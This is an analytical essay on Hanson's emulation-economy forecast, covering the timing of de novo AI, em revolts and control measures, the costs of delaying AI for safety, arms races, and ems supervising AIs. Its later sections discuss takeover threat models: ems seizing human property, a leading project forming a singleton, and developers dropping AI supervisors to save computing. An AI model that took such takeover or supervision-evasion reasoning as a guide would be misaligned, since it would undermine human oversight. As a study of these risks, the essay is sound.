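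This second reason is the stronger one, and most of the case for a long wait in calendar time depends on it. But adding more machines also improves AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions both men made in their debate, notes that the computing used in machine-learning runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, and that this increase was nearly always key to better performance. A laboratory in an emulation economy could make its training runs much larger by using more chips of an old design. Hanson's argument would hold only if further progress in AI depended mostly on new ideas, and he has usually credited hardware with more of that progress than his opponents did.

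### Was it the right survey?

Scott Alexander reviewed the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) and, according to McCluskey, complained that Hanson had set aside surveys that used validated techniques and relied on informal ones whose results fitted his own views. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had a similar complaint about samples not chosen by an objective standard, and gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example.

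Hanson has a reasonable defence of his question, though not of his sample. He told AI Impacts that people tend to say 40 or 50 years when asked when AI will arrive, but about twice as long when asked when most people will lose their jobs. If machines could do everything more cheaply, the two dates ought to be close. He attributes the gap to how people think about distant things, with too much confidence in simple theories and too little attention to messy details. Asking researchers what they have seen in their own subfield should avoid some of that.

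In 2016 AI Impacts tested Hanson's method in a larger survey. It asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and how much of the distance to human level the subfield had covered in that time. From 107 usable answers, AI Impacts calculated a median of 36 years from 2020 until human-level AI, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. Hanson suggested looking only at people with at least 20 years in their field. There were only eight of them, and their median was 142 years, compared with 24 for people with less than ten years.

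Veterans may know better how hard the problems are. But they also average over earlier decades, so if most of the progress was recent, their answers will make the remaining time look too long. Two thirds of all respondents said progress was accelerating, which favours the second explanation.

In his reply to the review, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson treats the likelihood of his scenario as a side topic on which he claims less expertise. The choice of survey matters less in an emulation economy than today. By the same conversion as before, 142 years becomes nine to ten months, and 36 years becomes about ten weeks. If Alexander is completely right, de novo AI comes a year or two earlier than Hanson's survey implies. That would still matter a lot to anyone who hoped to spend most of the emulation era preparing for de novo AI.

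### One good method, and cleverer researchers

McCluskey thought both surveys were worth having, but he objected mainly to how Hanson used the answers. Hanson used the typical subfield to estimate when AI as a whole would reach human level. This makes sense if a subfield is a task that AI has to master, such as vision, because a machine that can't do several of those tasks isn't general. It makes much less sense if a subfield is a guess about how to build intelligence, because most such guesses will fail and one good method can make the rest obsolete. McCluskey's example was neural networks, which were already displacing genetic algorithms (programs that improve by random variation and selection). The experts Hanson asked came from both kinds of subfield.

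McCluskey also thought Hanson had overlooked how clever the researchers would be. Hanson allowed that engineers might tweak ems to at most double their IQ, but argued that this would have little effect on his picture of em society. McCluskey cites an estimate by the economist Garett Jones that 40 more IQ points raise a country's productivity by 50%. AI research presumably benefits more from intelligence than truck driving does, so he finds it plausible that cleverer ems would more than double the rate of AI progress. A doubling would cut the wait from 13–27 months to about 7–13. Jones's estimate compares whole countries, so it is weak evidence for McCluskey's claim about AI progress, but it is hard to dispute that AI researchers would gain more from higher intelligence than the average worker.

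He gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about when de novo AI would arrive, granting Hanson's assumptions about ems. He still thought the book valuable if an em-dominated world lasted even one subjective decade, which is less than four days of ordinary time at Hanson's typical speed-up.

### How the forecast has fared

A century from 2012 is 2112, so nobody can say yet that the forecast was wrong. But the rates of progress behind it have proved much too slow for language. Cardie's and Kautz's answers implied that computers would need another 80 to 180 years to use language as well as people do. By 2026, language models were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses why forecasts shortened this year, and its reading list includes OpenAI's account of a model that disproved a central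 conjecture in discrete geometry.

McCluskey's objection about subfields has held up well. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes how AI converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text. The same review sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, a hand-entered database of facts about the world. Hanson had thought Cyc promising, but today's leading systems don't need it. However, the review also finds that Hanson was right about the importance of computing power and did slightly better than Yudkowsky overall.

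Cyc's failure suggests that the many-tools argument went wrong in assuming engineers would have to write each skill separately. Hanson may still be right that intelligence consists of a huge collection of specific skills. Language models do seem to have a great many, and no one insight produced them. But training one network on a vast amount of text gave it thousands of skills at once, so the number of skills was a poor guide to how long it would take to build them.

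Hanson has bet money on his views, with mixed results. *AI Boom Bet Offers* records that in 2014 he bet at 12 to 1 that workers' share of US income would not fall below 40% by 2025. He won that bet. He also bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. In autumn 2024, a snapshot of the forecasting site Metaculus showed a 1% chance of his winning. Fortune (2025) reported a revenue figure of $10 billion for the company by June 2025. Hanson was right that AI would be slow to take workers' income, but he seems to have badly underestimated how much customers would spend on it.

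Hanson bet Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, that ems would arrive before de novo AGI. In the same snapshot, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance on Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. That may now be too high, since Schons's optimistic guess for the first human emulation is the late 2040s.

Hanson did not obviously change his mind after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 he still expected the next great acceleration of growth "sometime in the next few centuries", a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which disputes his position. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), a discussion of another of his essays, quotes him saying that ems may plausibly "long remain more cost-effective than AIs on many important tasks".

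AI progress since 2012 makes a long wait for de novo AI look unlikely in our world, but an emulation economy would exist only if something had stopped AI from arriving first. If researchers had got stuck on a hard technical problem, Hanson's pessimism would deserve more weight in that world than in ours. If governments had held back nearly finished AI, there might be little left to do. Work that would take thirty years at today's pace would take two doublings of the emulation economy, or two months.

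## Who would pay for de novo AI, and who would lose by it?

Even if ems could build de novo AI in two months, somebody would have to pay for the work. Most people in an emulation economy would have no money to spare, and many would have good reason to hope the project failed.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an hour of engineering takes an em 100 units of computing, and each unit rents for one cent. At the subsistence wage, the hour sells for $1. A de novo AI does the same work with 10 units, which cost 10 cents. If only one firm has the AI, it can charge 99 cents and make a profit of 89 cents. If many firms have it, they undercut each other until the hour sells for about 10 cents. An em paid 10 cents could rent only a tenth of the computing it needs.

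*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) gets a similar result from a general model of an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. A worker's pay can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to replicate the work. Restrepo finds this fairly reassuring for humans, who would still earn something because their labour saves scarce computing. It is much worse for ems, because they need computing to run. If AI would need 10 units of computing to do a job, a human who does it saves the economy 10 units, but an em that uses 100 units to do it wastes 90.

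### Owners of hardware and owners of ems

Hardware owners would gain most reliably. In the example, each unit of computing produces ten times as much engineering as before, so it earns more unless the price of engineering falls more than tenfold. In Restrepo's model, output ends up growing as fast as computing, and almost all income goes to computing. Hardware owners would gain less if a single developer kept the AI to itself, because that developer could pay them the old rent and keep the extra income. They would therefore have some reason to fund more than one laboratory.

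People who own ems rather than hardware would lose. Someone who has paid for an engineer's scan and years of training holds an asset that AI would make nearly worthless. These owners might lobby against AI and would be slow to invest in it. But they couldn't stop an investor who owned only hardware, and one willing investor might be enough. On the earlier illustrative figures, 500,000 researcher-years of em labour would cost about $4.4 billion, not counting computing for experiments.

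Raising that much should be easy if investors expect to keep their profits. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, James Miller argued that a firm with good long-term prospects could borrow all it wanted, even if a rival had better ems. Shulman answered that this works only while lenders trust the courts. A firm whose ems had just set off an explosion of progress might be too powerful for any creditor to collect from. The same worry applies to de novo AI and would push investors towards projects they control. I doubt it would deter many of them, since an investor who stays out is no better protected if somebody else succeeds.

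### A million Alices

The workers have the most to lose. Shulman's post *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* is about ems replacing other ems, but its argument also applies to AI.

Millions of copies of one em, Alice, might work as programmers in a Google server farm, all specialising in the same programming language. If a new language replaces it, the Alices can't afford to retrain, because a subsistence wage leaves nothing for thousands of hours of study. An investor wouldn't retrain them one by one either, because it is far cheaper to teach a single em, Bob, and then copy him. The Bobs do the work for less, the Alices can no longer pay their rent, and Google prepares to switch the Alices off.

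Shulman doubted that the Alices would accept death without resisting. They are a close-knit group of millions who know they are about to die, so they might turn to politics or violence to get some capital. Other ems who expected the same fate could join them. Their success would depend more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on who legally owns the servers. Shulman concluded that the owners would probably lose their property unless they could make whole clans (all the copies of one person) submit to death, either by force or by shaping what the ems want. But anyone with that much control over ems could also use them to take over the world.

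A million Alices need 100 million units of computing for each hour of work, and an AI in Bob's place would need 10 million, so the temptation to evict the Alices would be very strong. But the Alices would also gain the Bobs as allies. The Bobs wanted the Alices evicted when that gave them computers to run on, but a general AI would put the Bobs out of work too.

### Hanson's reply

In When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap, Hanson answered that none of this requires unusually obedient people. Ordinary people in poor societies have accepted mass slavery, the killing of unproductive old people and the starvation of the poor, and most of those societies were not totalitarian. We are horrified by death partly because we are rich. Lenders would also anticipate the danger. They might have to promise each em a retirement, perhaps endless life in a slow and cheap virtual world, before it would borrow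 hardware. Societies that had few revolts without making such promises would have a competitive advantage.

Hanson listed six ways to prevent revolts without slavery. He had Bobs in mind, so the second column applies them to a general AI.

| Hanson's measure | If AI replaces every clan |
|---|---|
| Fit em bodies with hardware that can track and disable them | Still works |
| Introduce new versions slowly, so that rebels can't agree on a moment to act | Works, but owners lose profits while they wait |
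| Spread out copies that will become obsolete together | Fails, because copies everywhere become obsolete |
| Train each clan in several ways | Fails if AI can do all the jobs |
| Choose ems with no history of revolt, even in simulations | Works if the simulations are realistic enough |
| Let other copies of the same em own the hardware and do the evicting | Works, and the owners profit |

Shulman agreed that such methods could work, and took this to confirm that Hanson's scenario depends on powerful means of control. Hanson replied that repossessing bodies and checking workers' records are like what we already do with cars and job applicants, and come nowhere near creating a totalitarian world.

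I think Hanson is right that a successful revolt is unlikely, but mainly because the ems could be retired, which he mentions only in passing. He assumes that an em's running cost is proportional to its speed, so an em that slows from 1,000 times human speed to human speed would need a thousandth of the computing. A million retired Alices would use 100,000 units an hour. The AI frees 90 million, so the owner could retire every Alice with about 0.11% of the computing saved. Storage would add to this, because a slow em has as many memories as a fast one, but the total would still be small compared with the saving.

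Timing also weakens workers' motive to oppose de novo AI. If it is two calendar months away, workers running at 1,000 times human speed have about 167 subjective years to organise against it. But a full career takes only five calendar weeks, so nearly everyone working when the project begins would retire before it ends, and would be organising on behalf of later copies of themselves.

Working ems also couldn't easily stop the research by refusing to do it. A laboratory needs only one willing clan out of a few hundred, and it can make as many copies as it likes.

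### How docile would they be?

Bryan Caplan (2016), an economist and colleague of Hanson, expects hardly any resistance. He thinks most people, and so most legal systems, would not regard ems as human. The humans who made the first ems would choose whom to copy and how the copies lived, and could enslave them. Caplan argues that the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that the owner doesn't know how much they can do. With ems, an owner could find out by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, then punish any other copy that did worse. He expects human control to last because ems would be bred for docility, like farm animals. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because nobody has to spend money on breaking them.

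If Caplan is right, workers would have no influence over whether anyone builds AI. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that competition would favour the most productive people, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He says in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and that they aren't what motivates the few hundred most productive people alive. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked well under threat of execution. Hanson also points out in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned must therefore either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

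Peter McCluskey made a practical objection in a comment on Caplan's post. An owner who checks on ems once a day sees them only once every three or four years of their lives, about as often as shipowners a few centuries ago saw sailors on the longest voyages. Slavery has rarely worked well under such conditions. McCluskey expects companies that give their em managers more freedom to outcompete companies that humans control closely.

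Hanson has the stronger argument about research, because it is hard to get good ideas from people by threatening them. But a worker can be independent-minded and still accept deletion. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive. Employers could look for brilliant, argumentative people who hold that view and don't mind losing one copy if others carry on.

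Shulman expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members will die for the group's shared aims. These groups might be the most serious opponents of de novo AI. A member who would happily make way for a fresher copy of herself has no reason to welcome an AI that replaces the whole group. Superorganisms could also afford to act, because a group whose members all held back from making extra copies could keep its wages above subsistence and save the difference. It might spend the savings on blocking AI, or on building an AI that served its own aims. Building one seems more likely to me, because blocking works only if every rival stops building AI too.

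### Retired ems and living humans

If every em retired after a subjective century of work and then lived on at human speed, there would be about four retirees for every five workers. Hanson doesn't calculate this ratio, but it follows from his speed-up and monthly doubling time. The retirees would use less than a thousandth as much computing as the workers. Whether AI helped them would depend on what they owned. A retiree with shares in a server farm would get richer. One who relied on a landlord's promise would be in more danger, because the landlord could earn much more by running AI on the same hardware. Retirees could vote or sue, where the law let them, but they would be too slow to react to events, since a fast laboratory could do 20 subjective years of work in a retiree's week.

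Biological humans would be in a similar position, but richer. They would own nearly everything at the start, and AI would raise the return on what they own. Hanson calls a comfortable human retirement "a reasonable hope", and expects the human share of income to fall slowly. Caplan thinks ems would own nothing and humans would keep all the wealth.

The danger to humans is that someone will seize their property. In his review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib, Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year would be about 40%. That requires about 100 generations a year, or a new one every ten subjective years. With 25-year generations, the same 0.5% gives about 18%. In a 2016 comment at Econlib, after a public debate with Caplan about robots, Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at no more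 than 30%.

Caplan expects this danger only if ems have human personalities. In a shorter assessment for Econlib, he says docile ems would leave humans in charge, while human-like ones would probably turn on owners who contributed nothing to the economy. Humans who feared an em uprising might therefore pay for de novo AI to get workers without human pride or resentment, if they trusted its developers to control it.

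However, AI would also remove one of Hanson's reasons to hope that ems would respect human property. He argues that ems would hesitate to rob human retirees because ems retire too, and rely on the same laws and financial system. They would also have social ties to humans. An AI need not have such ties or expect to retire. Humans who backed AI to escape the ems would give up that protection and rely entirely on the developers having got the AI's aims right.

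Humans have the money to fund de novo AI, but I doubt they could block it for long. Hanson compares their control over ems with shareholders' control over public companies. If a human board met weekly for a month, its em managers would have more than 75 subjective years in that time to spend the budget. Human owners would do better to agree on a ban before the ems started work, but they would need other ems to enforce it.

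### Does cheap labour make AI less worth building?

Owners would pay for AI only if it saved them enough money. Historians have often argued that cheap labour discourages invention, and *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) collects their examples. H. J. Habakkuk thought that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the 19th century because American workers were scarce. Robert Allen argues that the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where lower wages meant it saved less money. Mark Elvin suggests that Chinese producers stopped using a sophisticated hemp-spinning wheel, and never adapted it for cotton, because labour was cheap.

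Ems would make labour cheaper than it has ever been. Before they arrive, an AI that costs 10 cents an hour and replaces a $100-an-hour engineer would save $99.90 an hour. Once ems do the same work for $1 an hour, that AI would save 90 cents an hour, less than 1% as much.

Acemoglu shows that scarce labour encourages inventions that make an extra worker less valuable, as a machine that takes over workers' tasks may do, and discourages inventions that make an extra worker more valuable. Plentiful labour has the opposite effects. An AI that replaces ems would probably make an extra em less valuable, while better tools and training for ems make an extra em more valuable. By this argument, an economy full of ems should put its money into improving them.

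One of Acemoglu's examples puts numbers on this. Let *L* be the supply of labour, with capital and land both fixed at 1. Let θ, between 0 and 1, measure how far machines have taken over from workers. Given the example's costs of invention, the developer's most profitable choice is

θ = 1 − *L*^(1/3)

When *L* is 1/64, θ is 3/4. With eight times as much labour, θ falls to 1/2.

But Acemoglu holds everything except labour constant, and in an emulation economy everything grows. If capital, land and labour all become *s* times larger while the cost of invention stays the same, the developer's best choice of θ is *s* times higher, up to a maximum of 1, because the developer pays for the invention once while the savings grow with the economy. This extension is not in Acemoglu's paper. After the eightfold increase in labour, growing the whole economy by half would bring θ back to 3/4, which takes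 about 18 days if the economy doubles every month.

In the engineering example, AI saves 1/111 as much per hour of work as it did before ems, so the total saving is as large only if there are 111 times as many hours of work. If ems begin by doing as much work as humans do now, and their number doubles every month, they will be doing 111 times as much in about seven months. Shulman notes that em labour would make up a far larger share of business costs than any software does today. If that share were 80%, an AI that did the same work for a tenth of the price would cut total business costs by 72%.

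Cheap ems would also make AI research cheaper. If researchers' wages fell from $100 an hour to $1, the labour needed to build AI would cost a hundredth as much, which would almost offset the smaller saving from automating each task. In Elvin's China, by contrast, cheap spinners did not make inventors equally cheap. The computing for experiments would not get cheaper with wages, and AI companies now spend about two thirds of their research money on it. So cheap labour might delay investment in AI for the first several months, but I don't think the delay would last much longer.

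### Better ems or AI?

During those months, improving ems would be the safer investment. A firm can sell a slightly better em straight away, but a half-finished AI may be worth little. Some improvements need no new understanding of the brain. Shulman thinks employers might raise productivity severalfold by restarting ems from their most productive saved state and deleting each copy after one short job. If this made ems five times as productive, the hour of engineering would take 20 units instead of 100, and an AI that needs 10 would save only 10 instead of 90.

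Bigger improvements would require experiments on the ems' education and software. Most alterations to the software would leave the em impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Someone would have to pay for the failures, and a firm that did so would need to stop other people from copying its successes, which they would be strongly tempted to do. A superorganism could prevent this piracy more easily, because its members could agree not to make unauthorised copies.

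Competition would make it hard for ems to refuse risky changes to themselves. When ems earn only subsistence wages, a clan that falls slightly behind can no longer afford its hardware. Shulman argues that clans could therefore be forced to adopt alterations that raise output, even if these also raise the risk of insanity or changed values. Over time this could produce a population that earlier humans and ems would have considered worthless. Cautious ems would have a reason to want de novo AI, if it could take over the work before competition changed them beyond recognition. They would also have a reason to want a world government that could stop the competition, which is the solution Shulman prefers.

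Whether improved ems would keep AI out of the market depends on how much they can improve. By the estimates given earlier, an em needs about 10,000 times as much computing as a de novo AI, so a fivefold gain in efficiency would hardly matter. Yudkowsky argued that engineers who understood ems well enough to close that gap could already write an AI. He compared closing it without that understanding to making an emulated bird vastly more efficient without knowing how the bird works. Hanson answered that the first ems would probably copy far more detail than they needed, so the early gains would come from leaving things out. That seems to explain the early gains, but it doesn't explain how ems could close the rest of the gap.

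Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compares the brain to dozens of old financial programs that survive only as tangled machine code. Engineers could run them but would find it very hard to learn from them how to write a general financial program. If brains are like that, engineers would soon run out of ways to improve ems and would learn little about AI from the improvements they made. By contrast, the online discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argues that an employer who could easily alter an em would remove whatever didn't help with the job, connect the rest directly to other software, and prefer a result with no claim to be a person. On that view, an economy of ems would quickly turn into an economy of purpose-built minds.

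We would learn from the first ems which view is closer to the truth. If deleting parts of an em usually broke it, investors who wanted large savings would have to pay for AI as a separate project, which opponents could at least identify and try to stop. But employers could reach something close to de novo AI through a series of small cost savings if ems were easy to alter, and opponents might never have a single project to block.

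## What would it cost a firm or a state to wait?

A laboratory with a nearly finished de novo AI can release it at once or spend longer checking that it does what its makers intend. If the economy doubles every 15 years, it grows by only 0.4% during a month of extra checks. If it doubles every month, it is twice as large after the same delay and 64 times as large after six months.

But fast ems need much less than a month to think. An em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a subjective year in under nine hours, and even this economy grows by only about 0.8% in that time. The table compares the two economies. These figures and the later worked examples are simple arithmetic on assumed doubling times, not forecasts by Hanson or his critics.

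| Length of delay | Growth if the economy doubles every 15 years | Growth if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours (a subjective year at 1,000 times speed) | 0.005% | 0.8% |
| 3.7 days (a subjective decade) | 0.05% | 9% |
| 1 month (83 subjective years) | 0.4% | twofold |
| 6 months (500 subjective years) | 2.3% | 64-fold |
| 1 year (1,000 subjective years) | 5% | 4,096-fold |

A firm or state that stops to think for a year now misses about 5% growth. In an emulation economy that doubled every month, it would miss only 0.8% during a subjective year if its ems ran at about 1,000 times human speed. Cutting the doubling time from 15 years to one month makes growth 180 times faster, so a year of thought would miss less growth than it does now only if the ems ran at more than 180 times human speed. At 10 times human speed, a subjective year would take more than five weeks, and the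 economy would more than double in that time.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes an example from *Superintelligence* in which an em running at 10,000 times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Waiting for a four-hour afternoon means giving up 0.4% of growth, the same as waiting for a month today. During that wait, a developer could have ems write a thesis on every way its AI might fail.

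Safety work is rarely just thinking, though. If a tenth of a one-year safety programme is training runs and tests that faster thinking doesn't shorten, the programme takes 37 days instead of nine hours, and the economy grows 2.3-fold in that time. Anything that needs biological humans, such as a trial with human users or a vote in a human parliament, also takes as long as it does now.

### What a firm loses

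The rest of the economy keeps growing while one firm waits, so the 64-fold figure doesn't mean that a six-month delay destroys most of the world's output. A firm with no rivals loses only the sales it would have made in those months. Its market keeps doubling, so the AI will be worth more when it comes out. If the AI would otherwise have sold for 24 months, and investors discount future profits at the economy's growth rate, a one-month delay costs a twenty-fourth of its value.

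Rivals make waiting much more expensive. Suppose a laboratory uses $1 billion of hardware for six months of tests, while a competitor rents out the same amount and reinvests the income. The competitor ends up with $64 billion of hardware and can run 64 times as many experiments. It may also release its AI first and earn monopoly profits.

Salamon suggests that ems might take a longer view than humans, because they could live indefinitely and would already have seen one radical change in technology. That may make them willing to think for a long time before acting, but it is less likely to make them willing to wait six calendar months, which an em running at Hanson's typical speed would experience as five full careers.

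### Countries that ban a productive technology

A government could make all firms wait. Shulman gave a reason in 2010 to doubt that such a rule would last, though he was writing about the routine deletion of ems in superorganisms. If one country outlawed this while economies were doubling every few weeks, a country that allowed it could soon have most of the world's wealth and military power. The country with the ban would then either repeal it or be overpowered.

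Superorganisms would also be dangerous enemies. Shulman imagines a war in which whoever strikes first destroys the other side, but retaliation kills 90% of the attackers. Ordinary human attackers would each face a 90% chance of death, so they would have a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism would lose only copies, and could replace them using the hardware it captured.

The faster economies grow, the sooner a country that bans a useful technology falls behind. Suppose two countries start at equal size and one bans a technology that halves the time an economy takes to double. If the technology cuts the doubling time from 15 years to seven and a half, the country that allows it will be 64 times as large as the other after 90 years. If it cuts the doubling time from one month to half a month, the same gap will open in six months.

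Refusing a productive technology would do a country less damage if the technology didn't raise the growth rate. If deleting and restarting ems made them five times as productive but left growth unchanged, a country that banned the practice would have a fifth of its neighbour's output but fall no further behind. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the same distinction. Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth speeds up as a country gets richer, an early lead keeps widening.

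Even a short delay would mean a large loss in a fast-growing economy. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models poor countries that adopt AI ten years after rich ones. In its central scenario, their average income after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been with immediate adoption. If economies doubled every month, a country only ten weeks behind the leader would be a fifth of the leader's size.

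Governments already think about AI in terms of relative growth. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could separate countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and lists deregulation among the ways the Trump administration is pursuing American dominance. If fear of falling behind influences policy at today's growth rates, it would presumably have more influence when six months could decide who falls behind.

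### Would a ban on de novo AI last?

Shulman's argument also applies well to an AI that already works. If it does an em's job with a tenth of the computing power, a country that refuses to use it will fall behind quickly.

The argument is much weaker for research. An unfinished AI may earn little, so a country that bans AI research could lose almost no output at first, and might gain some if its researchers moved to more profitable work. Hanson's post *A Post-Em-Era Hint* points out that the innovations behind each new era didn't change the growth rate of the era they appeared in. Digital computers, for example, have not made the industrial economy double any faster, though ems would be impossible without them. If that pattern holds, a country could ban de novo AI and see no harm in its growth figures until somebody else finished one.

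By then it might be too late to repeal the ban. A country can begin restarting ems the day it lifts a ban on doing so, but after lifting a ban on AI research it still has to do the research. If the research took six months and a neighbour was already growing twice as fast, the neighbour would pull ahead by a factor of 64 in that time.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) describe how a state with a few months of sole access to advanced AI could use it to speed up all its other research. Rivals only months behind might then be many generations of technology behind. A lead that large would make it much easier to disarm a nuclear power than a lead of one generation would. Leads of a few months aren't unusual. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union took four years even with spies inside the American project. A government that expects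 this will want its own AI programme, even if it would prefer that nobody had one. It may also accept too much risk, because an accident would threaten everyone while the gains would go mainly to the winner.

However, a latecomer might not have to repeat the research. Forethought thinks copying is the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. The leading country's firms would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the factories are. Forethought concludes that only a determined, well-coordinated effort could stop the technology from spreading. Superorganisms might manage this, since Shulman expects them to be good at preventing piracy.

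Cautious governments would probably allow research and ban only the use of finished AI. This reduces output only slightly while nobody else uses AI, and it lets a country respond within days if a neighbour starts using it. But every country would then have an AI that was almost ready, and each would worry about being the last to switch it on.

The countries with the ban could also overpower the one without it, a possibility that Shulman's choice between repeal and defeat leaves out. Suppose a country with 5% of world output starts using AI and its output doubles twice as fast as everyone else's. It would need a little over four months to overtake the rest of the world combined. In that time, ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have about 350 subjective years to agree on a response. The other countries could start by cutting off trade, which would hurt because, as Forethought notes,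 no country today can make advanced chips entirely by itself.

States that agreed to wait would have to notice a violation before they could punish it. Shulman and Armstrong think AI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not rare materials and large, specialised plants. Inspectors would have to watch skilled people and computers everywhere. A state that cheated successfully might also become too strong to punish.

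Ems could make inspection easier. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams containing copies from each side's superorganism. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and their hosts would regularly restore them to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't take military secrets home. This would remove one of states' main reasons for refusing inspections. But every country would still have to let inspectors into all its large computers, and agree to do so before any country got far enough ahead to refuse.

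### A lead of 4,000 years

The case for caution rests on what a leader could do before anyone else has ems. Salamon uses the atomic bomb as a model in a 2011 talk, later released by MIRI (2014), the research institute where Salamon and Shulman then worked. The United States had the bomb four years before any other country. If the leading project in an AI arms race got ems first and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead would give the ems 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

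In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses a shorter lead and faster ems. At 100,000 times human speed, a six-month lead would give the ems the equivalent of 50,000 years to work on the control problem before other ems could compete. They could finish sooner by making copies of themselves to work on separate parts of the problem. If the project used its lead to form a singleton, a single decision-making body that controls the whole world, the ems could take as long as they liked.

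| Lead by the calendar | At 10 times human speed | At 1,000 times | At 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 83 years | 8,300 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |
| 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years | 400,000 years |

Delay would also sacrifice little growth at this stage. While only one project has ems, humans still do nearly all the world's work, and the economy grows by about 2% in six months instead of 64-fold. The leader would therefore have its centuries of thinking time just before delay began to sacrifice much more growth.

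However, the project would need an enormous amount of hardware. On Schons's and Hanson's assumptions about how much computing power an em needs, running one at 1,000 times human speed would take the equivalent of 20 million GPUs, and running one at 100,000 times would take two billion. Salamon says the argument depends on plentiful hardware. Hardware might be plentiful if scanning or brain modelling delayed emulation until long after computers were powerful enough. Otherwise the first ems would be slow, and at 10 times human speed a six-month lead would give them only five years of subjective time.

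The leader would also have to spend its time on safety. Bostrom assumes that the first ems are "cooperative, safety-focused, and patient", and that nobody disturbs them. But they would be under great pressure to do other work. In the earlier wage example, the owner of the first ems would give up $99 for every hour they spent on safety. For a thousand ems working 2,000 hours a year for 4,000 subjective years, that comes to almost $800 billion. The true loss would be smaller, because so much extra labour would push wages down, but few shareholders would ignore it. Once competition has pushed the price of em labour down to $1 an hour, safety research costs almost nothing in lost wages, but by then the leader's rivals have ems too.

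Finally, thousands of years of thought are less useful without experiments. Only two three-month training runs fit back to back in six months, even if an em experiences 25,000 years during each one. The ems could plan both runs extremely well, but a flaw that appears only in a finished AI would still surprise them.

Bostrom admits in a note that the leader may have a shorter lead and may fail to form a singleton. How long a lead would last depends on how many rivals there are and how closely they follow.

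### When rivals have ems too

A lead in ideas would disappear quickly once a rival had equally fast ems. If the rival were six months of human thinking behind, its ems could do that thinking in less than four and a half hours. The leader would still have six subjective months to use for caution, but a human team with the same lead would have just as long, so running faster gives the leader no extra safety relative to the rival.

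A lead in experiments would last longer. If the leader is two training runs ahead, the rival may still need six months to catch up, during which the leader's ems can think for 500 subjective years. They would be much safer than a human team with the same lead, although the rival's ems would have just as long to look for a way to catch up without running the experiments.

Fast thinking could help even when nobody is ahead. If all the laboratories have to wait three months for each new generation of AI, their ems have 250 subjective years to study the previous one. This helps if AI progress depends mainly on experiments and safety depends mainly on thought, but much less if the important safety questions also need large experiments.

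Salamon also points out that computers seem slower to faster minds. Yudkowsky jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Salamon argues that this drop would stop for ems, because they would speed up along with the computers. If an AI on a new machine does in one second what used to take it 17 minutes, a human supervisor can no longer follow it, but an em sped up by the same factor of 1,000 would see it working at the old pace.

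Copying ems would help too. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon expects fast ems in many copies to find it easier to monitor AIs that are less like humans. This partly answers Shulman and Armstrong's worry that developers would give AIs so much computing power that the AIs became too fast or too numerous for humans to supervise in detail.

But ems need so much more computing than de novo AI that, even with only one em supervisor for every 1,000 AIs, the supervisors would use ten times as much hardware as the AIs. A developer in a hurry could free more than 90% of its computers by switching the supervisors off.

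## How many rivals would there be, and how close together?

How rushed developers are depends on how many rivals they have and how far behind those rivals are. Hanson and Shulman argued about this in November 2008 with regard to the race to build the first ems, in posts and comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted. A race to de novo AI would come afterwards, but the winners of the first race would enter it with most of the money, hardware and trained researchers.

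### Dozens of projects and a one-year lead

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build ems if a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The exclusive right to make ems that undercut human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so society might gain even from a trillion-dollar project with the same odds. But Hanson argued that nobody who controls a trillion dollars would believe in such a project, because too many clever-sounding people make crazy claims. Most of the groups with smaller budgets would fail within a decade, and their failures would show the others what not to try.

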